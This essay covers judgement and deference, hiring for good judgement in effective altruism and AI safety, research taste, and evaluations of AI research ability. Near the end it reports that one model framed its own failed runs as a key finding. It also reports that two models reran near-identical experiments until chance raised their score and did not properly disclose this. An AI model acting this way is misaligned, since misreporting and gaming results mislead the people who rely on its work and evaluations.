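The six perspectives are also not independent evidence. Kahneman described to McKinsey a classic experiment in which people guess the number of coins in a jar. The average of independent guesses gets more accurate as more people guess, but if people hear one another, later guesses shift towards the first. The advertiser produced both the gut feeling and the spreadsheet herself, and her partner may have heard only her enthusiastic description. She would learn more by showing her partner both versions before saying which she prefers.

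### Why the weights are heuristics too

The weights can draw on understanding, such as the thought that marketers ought to know about adverts, or on experience, such as the partner having given good advice on similar problems before. Even so, Cotton-Barratt thinks people almost always choose the weights heuristically and rarely put them into words.

To combine six estimates properly, the advertiser would need to know how accurate each source is and how far each pair of sources tends to err together. That is 21 figures, 6 for accuracy and 15 for the pairs. She would have to estimate them all from past decisions of the same kind, of which she may have made two or three, and then decide how far to trust the results. At some point she has to stop calculating and use a rule of thumb.

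This is convincing for one-off choices but less so for decisions people make repeatedly. Kahneman and Klein report a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared human judgement with mechanical formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the humans in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. In another study, a researcher had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from a personality test and worked out what weight each clinician gave to each part of the test. On new patients, a formula using a clinician's own weights was almost always more accurate than the clinician. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people apply their weights inconsistently.

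An employer who hires fifty programmers a year should therefore probably write down how much weight to give the test, the reference and the interview, and stick to those weights. The weights could still be rules of thumb, which is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's claim, but the employer has less reason to leave them implicit. The charity hiring one programmer has too few similar cases to build or check a formula.

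### Adopting someone else's view

It is sometimes sensible to let another person's opinion settle a matter. In *Deferring*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) distinguishes two reasons to do this. Epistemic deferring means giving someone's view more weight than your own because you think they are better placed to know, as when a patient takes a doctor's word. Deferring to authority means going along with someone because of a formal or social expectation. In his example, you are helping a friend cook and cut the carrots the friend's way, even though you think another way is better.

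The case for epistemic deferring is that, on most questions, we can find someone who would judge better than we do if they knew the facts we know. Deferring is right to the extent that we want accuracy above all and will make the effort to find out what that person would think. These conditions often hold only partly, in which case Cotton-Barratt suggests deferring partially. For example, if friends and family all prefer job Y, that might settle a close decision but not override a clear preference for job X.

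Suppose the charity's director gives the applicant a 60% chance of doing well and an engineer says 30%. If the director counts the engineer's view twice as heavily as her own, her estimate becomes 40%. She still hires under the milder payoffs used earlier, which make hiring worthwhile if the chance is above one third. She would turn the applicant down only if she deferred almost completely to the engineer.

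Cotton-Barratt thinks epistemic deferring makes sense early in learning a subject that has agreed measures of progress, such as a branch of chemistry or riding a unicycle. The learner should assume that the teacher is right while staying intensely curious about why. Deferring also makes sense for someone who doesn't aim to master a topic but has a question important enough to justify finding the right person to ask. He is less sure what to advise in fields without agreed measures, such as deciding which of the world's problems deserve priority. Even there, people can ask for advice and let it guide their thinking without deferring to anyone.

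Deferring to authority is mostly a choice about whether to join the arrangement. A large software project, for example, can't wait until everyone agrees on the design. Cotton-Barratt advises employees to tell the boss when they disagree with an instruction they are following, since the boss may then explain it better or reconsider. He argues that effective altruists are too reluctant to ask for this kind of deference. He also argues that groups without it tend to press people to share the same beliefs, which coordinates them less well and harms their thinking more.

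### How deferring goes wrong

Deferring can go wrong because you choose the wrong person or, less obviously, because you communicate too little with the right one. Cotton-Barratt calls the second problem insufficient bandwidth. An engineer may be better than the director at choosing a programmer but still give worse advice after a two-minute phone call, because he doesn't know what the job involves. Bandwidth is lowest when you guess what an expert would say from an article they once wrote, and high when you can question them for three hours.

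Deferring can also slow learning. People find out where their models fail by acting on them, so a director who always takes the engineer's choice never tests her own models. She can still get some of this benefit by writing down her own choice first. Cotton-Barratt adds that people forget which of their beliefs they borrowed, so they don't notice when they know enough to stop deferring. They can also come to believe something their boss meant only as a working assumption.

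Long chains of deferral make a view look better supported than it is. A commenter, calebp, gave the example of Jemima, who announces that people whose names begin with J are very clever. Mark defers to her, Mary defers to both of them, and Bill then sees three people in agreement, though only Jemima had any evidence. Suppose her evidence should triple the odds that the claim is true. Bill should then move from even odds to 75%, but if he treats the three opinions as independent evidence, he multiplies the odds by 27 and reaches 96%.

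Cotton-Barratt sees no good alternative to basing many beliefs on such chains, because nobody can identify the experts in every field. He prefers that a group defer openly to one source, such as an expert report, and likes it when someone occasionally shortens the chain by going back to the evidence.

Michael Plant found the post "tone-deaf, indeed chilling" at a time when he thought effective altruism's leaders were pushing an agenda. Cotton-Barratt answered that he had hoped to prevent blind obedience by separating the two kinds of deferring, and that he would like slightly less deferring overall. Another commenter, HowieL, objected that "deferring to authority" suggests bowing to power, and that most of the examples were about acting on someone's decision without adopting their view. Cotton-Barratt suggested "delegating choices" instead, which is a better name because he wants people to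 be able to follow a plan and keep their own opinion of it.

Plant himself worried about epistemic deferring. He said people often heard his arguments about measuring wellbeing, could think of no objection, and deferred to the charity evaluator GiveWell anyway. By Cotton-Barratt's test, that may be reasonable for a busy donor, but not for someone who hopes to master the subject.

### The later debate about deference

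Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, starts from the same premise, that nobody can be an expert on most of the questions they care about, and asks how to limit the damage. His main example is his own field, preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. In 2016 he justified his work on decision theory with a long argument about the design of agents. He now wishes he had said that his main reasons were that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on the danger, was working on it, that it seemed interesting, and that he knew maths. He thinks deference to Yudkowsky led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build dangerous systems. If people had said whom they were following, others could have examined one man's reasons instead of facing an apparent consensus.

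Wei Dai, a commenter, objected that admitting to deference was too weak a remedy. He said that several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious to him at the time, and that people planning to spend a career on the problem could have studied the strategy themselves. Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these questions could take a career, and that he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer, but was asking what to do about the deference that remains. Cotton-Barratt's criteria favour Dai on this example, because these people were seeking mastery in a field without agreed measures of progress. But they would still have needed to defer on some things while they learned, and admitting that takes little effort.

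Benson-Tilsen's sequel, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, suggests giving your own estimate separately from the one you reached after listening to others. The director would tell her board, "I'd have said 60%, but the engineer said 30%, so I'm at 40%." A board member who has also spoken to the engineer would know not to count the engineer's opinion twice. The sequel also suggests saying what would make you stop trusting the person you defer to. Someone who can't follow an argument about virology can still notice that a virologist's earlier confident claims turned out to be false.

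These habits don't fix a problem that Benson-Tilsen had described in *Dangers of deference* (2022). Someone who borrows a conclusion doesn't get the detailed reasoning behind it, so they can't tell how to revise it when the facts change. In a comment on a LessWrong copy of the post, one researcher's answer was to defer mainly about what is worth investigating. When a trusted colleague states a surprising view, this researcher makes a note to look into it but doesn't adopt it yet. This resembles Cotton-Barratt's advice to use other people's models as clues, and it suits people who have time to follow them up.

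Emrik, a commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post, thought that decision-makers, who usually have less time, should treat other people's opinions differently from experts. Someone facing a high-stakes choice should use all the available evidence, including other people's opinions. An expert whom many others consult should be slow to absorb colleagues' opinions, because the group gains more from independent estimates. Groups might gain from independent amateurs too. *11 ways to be less deferential*, a later LessWrong post, recommends forming views on large questions without waiting to read everything, partly because well-informed people tend to think less independently. That seems better advice for starting a discussion than for settling a decision, because an ignorant opinion can be independent and still deserve very little weight.

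## Good judgement in hiring, research and AI strategy

Anyone who chooses an adviser, an employee or a researcher to fund has to assess that person's judgement. Employers in effective altruism and AI safety do this all the time. Surveys show that these employers value good judgement highly, but don't measure how well they recognise it.

### What employers ask for

In 2020, attendees at the EA Leaders Forum, a meeting for leading figures in effective altruism, rated how much they wanted various traits in newcomers over the next five years. According to 80,000 Hours, good judgement came first with 5.8, analytical intelligence second with 5.1, and creativity last with 3.1.

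A Forum reader called Alex objected that judgement was likely to win because, in the ordinary sense, it is useful in nearly all jobs, while the other traits on the list seemed useful in only some or many. Todd replied that the survey had used his own narrower definition, though he wasn't sure how many people had taken it in and thought most might mean something broader. He added that people often discussed how to improve judgement and looked for it when hiring, which also suggested to him that they valued it. Cotton-Barratt had filled in the survey with his own broader notion in mind, and didn't remember paying much attention to the definition supplied.

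So the 5.8 probably averages answers about different things, and Alex's objection holds for anyone who answered as Cotton-Barratt did. He accepted that judgement in the broad sense is useful almost everywhere, but thought it mattered more where feedback is poor. His point about feedback supports the ranking better than the survey does.

In *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, Moss and Sleegers (2025) surveyed 25 people at a later meeting of the movement's decision-makers. Judgement was again among the highest-rated traits. Altruism and honesty also rated well, while analytical intelligence had dropped into the lower group. On a separate list of skills, leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 out of 7. Respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, and several said they felt rushed.

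On average, respondents valued hiring their first-choice candidate rather than their second at $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. At that value, an assessment that raised an employer's chance of picking the stronger of two senior finalists from 60% to 70% would be worth about $45,500. This figure is very rough, because respondents found these questions especially confusing and a few large answers can raise an average.

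More recent surveys of AI safety employers are less informative about judgement. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports no result on it. The closest finding is that employers wanted applicants to publish their work, partly to show that they are "reasonable". Employers also said they struggled to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and Europeans who know about AI.

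MATS Research, which runs fellowships for people entering AI safety research, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that research taste, the ability to choose promising research questions and approaches before the results are known, may be the most essential skill to cultivate and the most elusive. Employers expect AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years and to make research taste and strategic judgement more important. They already see experienced engineers reject badly designed AI-written code that junior engineers accept. MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions.

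None of these surveys measured anyone's judgement or checked whether hires with better judgement did better work. Employers also may not want good judgement in everyone they hire. 80,000 Hours suggests that a team can benefit from people who champion ideas that are probably wrong, and that a little overconfidence may help them do it.

### Assessing someone else's judgement

Suppose the charity director now needs a deputy to decide which projects the charity takes on. A coding test won't help her choose one, but she can look at applicants' track records, set them some work, ask former colleagues about them, or question them about past decisions.

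A forecasting record is the easiest of these to score, but it has to be long. Suppose one applicant gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right in the long run and another gets 60%. If each answers 20 separate questions, the better forecaster will tie or lose about 31% of the time. With 100 questions each, this falls to about 8%. Few applicants will have answered 100 scored questions on anything like a charity's work. Even a long record doesn't show whether the applicant would have asked the right questions, because someone else usually chose them.

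A work trial can test this if the employer leaves the task open enough. Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted longer trials, because a three-month fellowship project often doesn't show whether someone can do research independently or does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but produce less research. A month is probably enough to see whether someone works well with a team, but it is too short to learn whether she chose a good research direction.

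AI safety employers rely most on references from people whose standards they already know. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS proposes a standard form on which mentors would rate each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. That would help, provided employers also kept track of each mentor's past ratings. If a mentor has called eight of her last ten fellows exceptionally independent, an employer learns little when she says it again. References also favour applicants who have already worked with somebody well known.

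Cotton-Barratt advises learners to ask about surprising decisions, and recruiters can do the same. If an applicant once closed a project that still seemed to be going well, the director might ask her what she knew at the time and what would have changed her mind. But applicants can rehearse such stories and improve them with hindsight. Cotton-Barratt's account also suggests that if people hold most of their heuristics without putting them into words, an interview about reasons will favour articulate applicants over some with better heuristics.

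The director should probably combine these methods. She could read something the applicant published before the outcome was known, ask the applicant what she now thinks she got wrong, and then pay her for a week to decide which of the charity's problems to tackle first. The director still won't find out whether that choice would have worked, but she will see how the applicant made it.

### Research taste

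The LessWrong post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* draws on the AI researchers Chris Olah and Neel Nanda and defines research taste as the "intuitions and good judgment" behind a researcher's open-ended decisions. It distinguishes strategic taste, used to choose what to pursue, from tactical taste, used to choose how to pursue it.

In Cotton-Barratt's terms, both are object-level judgement about research. A researcher uses understanding to predict what an experiment will show and heuristics to decide when to give up on it. Tactical taste should be easier to learn, because an experiment may give a result within a day, while a research direction can take years to succeed or fail.

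For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts to design machine-learning experiments and observed tactical taste in practice. In the runs they reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varied from one run to the next, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. For example, if an unchanged system scores 70, 72 and 71 on three runs, a new version that scores 72 once may be no better. They also typically changed only one thing per experiment. A mentor could explain either habit in a minute, so some research heuristics are easier to teach in words than Cotton-Barratt's general warning suggests.

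Strategic taste takes longer to teach. MATS sees fellowships as a way to develop taste under a mentor, and recommends exposing researchers to forecasting, the economics of computing power, and arguments about which AI threats are plausible. But a senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, which limits how many can learn from a mentor. 80,000 Hours reports anecdotally that many people found it most helpful to debate difficult questions with others who have good judgement.

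A student may pick up a mentor's personal preferences as well as their taste. The AI company Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals, and built a test called TASTE from 92 of the comparisons. It estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a LessWrong discussion, *TASTE: can AI models judge AI safety research proposals*, a reader asked if the researchers had agreed more than chance only after talking to one another, and the reply was yes. Students would therefore do well to get a second mentor's opinion before the two mentors have discussed the matter.

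MATS doesn't mention Cotton-Barratt, and the LessWrong post on research taste credits Olah and Nanda. Both give his advice some independent support, though all of these people move in overlapping circles. His 2020 post has most clearly influenced other writing about judgement. 80,000 Hours and a 2021 critique of motivated reasoning in effective altruism link to it, and Aird includes it in his collection of definitions.

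### A strategic choice with little feedback

Todd thinks judgement matters so much in strategy because feedback is scarce. A startup can see what brings in revenue, and an engineer can use established formulas. But an existential catastrophe can happen only once, and people trying to prevent one often work in fields too new to have reliable rules of thumb. Even in global health, where the data are relatively good, there has been a huge debate about whether deworming is cost-effective.

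MATS describes a strategic choice of this kind. Most technical employers currently want "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an established research agenda, but MATS thinks it may be more valuable to train people who can set agendas. Most of the technical organisations it interviewed expect "connectors", who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years as AI does more of the iterating.

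Suppose, using invented numbers, that an iterator is worth 1 to the field and a connector is worth 4, but only one in five people who train as connectors succeeds and the rest contribute nothing. Training a would-be connector is then worth 0.8 on average, so a programme should train iterators. If AI cuts an iterator's value to 0.5, the programme should train connectors instead. To choose between them, it would need to know how often connector training works and how soon AI will do iterators' jobs, and it has little data on either.

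A reader asked whether anyone had checked how well MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up. The reply was that nobody had explicitly done so, but its predictions seemed "directionally correct" and it would be worth looking again in two years. This lack of feedback is partly avoidable. MATS could write down what share of job adverts it expects to be for connectors at the end of 2027, then count the adverts, though it will never see how the field would have developed if it had trained different people.

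### AI tools for better decisions

Some of Cotton-Barratt's recent work is about using AI to improve foresight. In February 2026 he, Lizka Vaintrob, Oly Sourbut and Rose Hadshar published Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, an overview of tools that they think near-term AI could make possible. *Design sketches* followed five days later, with more detail on forecasting, scenario planning and the analysis of public information. Most of the tools fit one of the ingredients in the 2020 post fairly well, though they aren't sorted that way.

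| Proposed tool | What it would do | Main ingredient supported |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient superforecasting | Turn an ordinary question into precise ones and estimate probabilities | Understanding |
| Scenario planning on tap | Simulate a plan many times and find what drives the different outcomes | Understanding |
| Automated deep briefings | Gather the relevant facts before a decision | Understanding |
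| Guardian angels | Warn people in real time before they do something they might regret | Heuristics |
| Reflection scaffolding | Coach people through tricky situations by asking questions | Meta-level judgement |
| Reliability tracking | Show how well someone's past statements on a topic have held up | Meta-level judgement |

The scenario planner would first identify the key actors. It would then simulate events over time, with AI playing each actor and a "game master" program determining what their choices lead to. It would repeat this hundreds of times. MATS could use one to vary the date when AI takes over iterators' work and see which dates would change its best choice. But if the game master is biased, every run will share the bias, and nobody can fully check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Forecasts are easier to improve because developers can score them as soon as the answers are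 known, so AI may help people with prediction well before it can reliably help them decide how much weight to give a rule.

Forethought warns that these tools could help "unsavoury actors as much as or more than society at large". A schemer could use them to plan, and if better answers always require more computing power, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought hopes that wide distribution would reduce these dangers. Its best guess is that building the tools will do more good than harm, but it calls this "a judgement call that's worth revisiting". Making that call means weighing a general rule, not to arm bad actors, against an uncertain prediction about who will benefit most. Cotton-Barratt described this sort of conflict in 2020, using the advert.

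### How good is AI's own research judgement?

In a 2025 post about AI, Cotton-Barratt divided intelligence into two parts. Crystallised intelligence is how well a system performs using stored knowledge and very little thinking. Fluid intelligence is how much better it performs when it thinks things through. The Go-playing program AlphaGo had a trained network that suggested good moves at once and a search procedure that explored where they led. It then learned from games against itself, which turned the results of its searches into stored knowledge.

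The distinction between heuristics and understanding is different from the one between crystallised and fluid thinking. The 2020 post separates beliefs about the world from rules about decisions, and either can be stored or worked out afresh. Knowing how long programmers usually stay in a job is part of understanding, yet it is stored knowledge. A rule about when to stop deliberating is a heuristic, and people use it to control their fluid thinking. In a human parallel to AlphaGo's learning, a director who has carefully worked out the same answer for several similar cases may start using it as a rule.

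Cotton-Barratt also wrote that language models could not yet produce new knowledge that was very helpful by civilisation's standards. That described early 2025, and AI progress has since made it out of date. Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports that AI now does a large amount of AI research and development inside leading companies.

TasteVal measures one part of research judgement, which is how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results. A model gets one of eight research problems and describes the experiments it wants, and a separate AI writes the code and runs them. Each attempt has 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and their best attempt on each task became the standard. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the chip time gets a multiplier of 2.

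Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40 hours. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring the time taken, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

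TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did the human experts' submissions. The models were, however, worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. When Jaffe and Sherburn ran four of the tasks without telling the models how the work would be scored, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

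Models do less well on ordinary research work. The research group Epoch AI tests them on tasks from its own staff's jobs and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two top-scoring models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on those involving judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models being tested.

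Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models took the test in November, and again none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Even the two models that top Epoch's index of general capability fell short.

A third test required an original idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after adjusting for running time. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this. Both models are older than Opus 5.5, but newer models also failed to match the published method, even though they apparently knew it.

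These results are compatible with TasteVal, which gives models a well-defined problem and usually a quick, reliable score. Kahneman and Klein expect people to develop good intuitions in much the same conditions. Epoch's staff more often want a model to decide what matters, and they count work as a failure if it falls short on any requirement. A model can therefore beat experts at designing experiments and still produce a report that its employer would send back.

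For a programme choosing whom to train, this is evidence that AI will take over iterators' work before connectors'. It is much less clear how long connectors would keep that advantage. At the recent rate, the leading models' efficiency on TasteVal doubles over a three-month fellowship, and TasteVal can't show whether their ability to choose problems is improving as fast.
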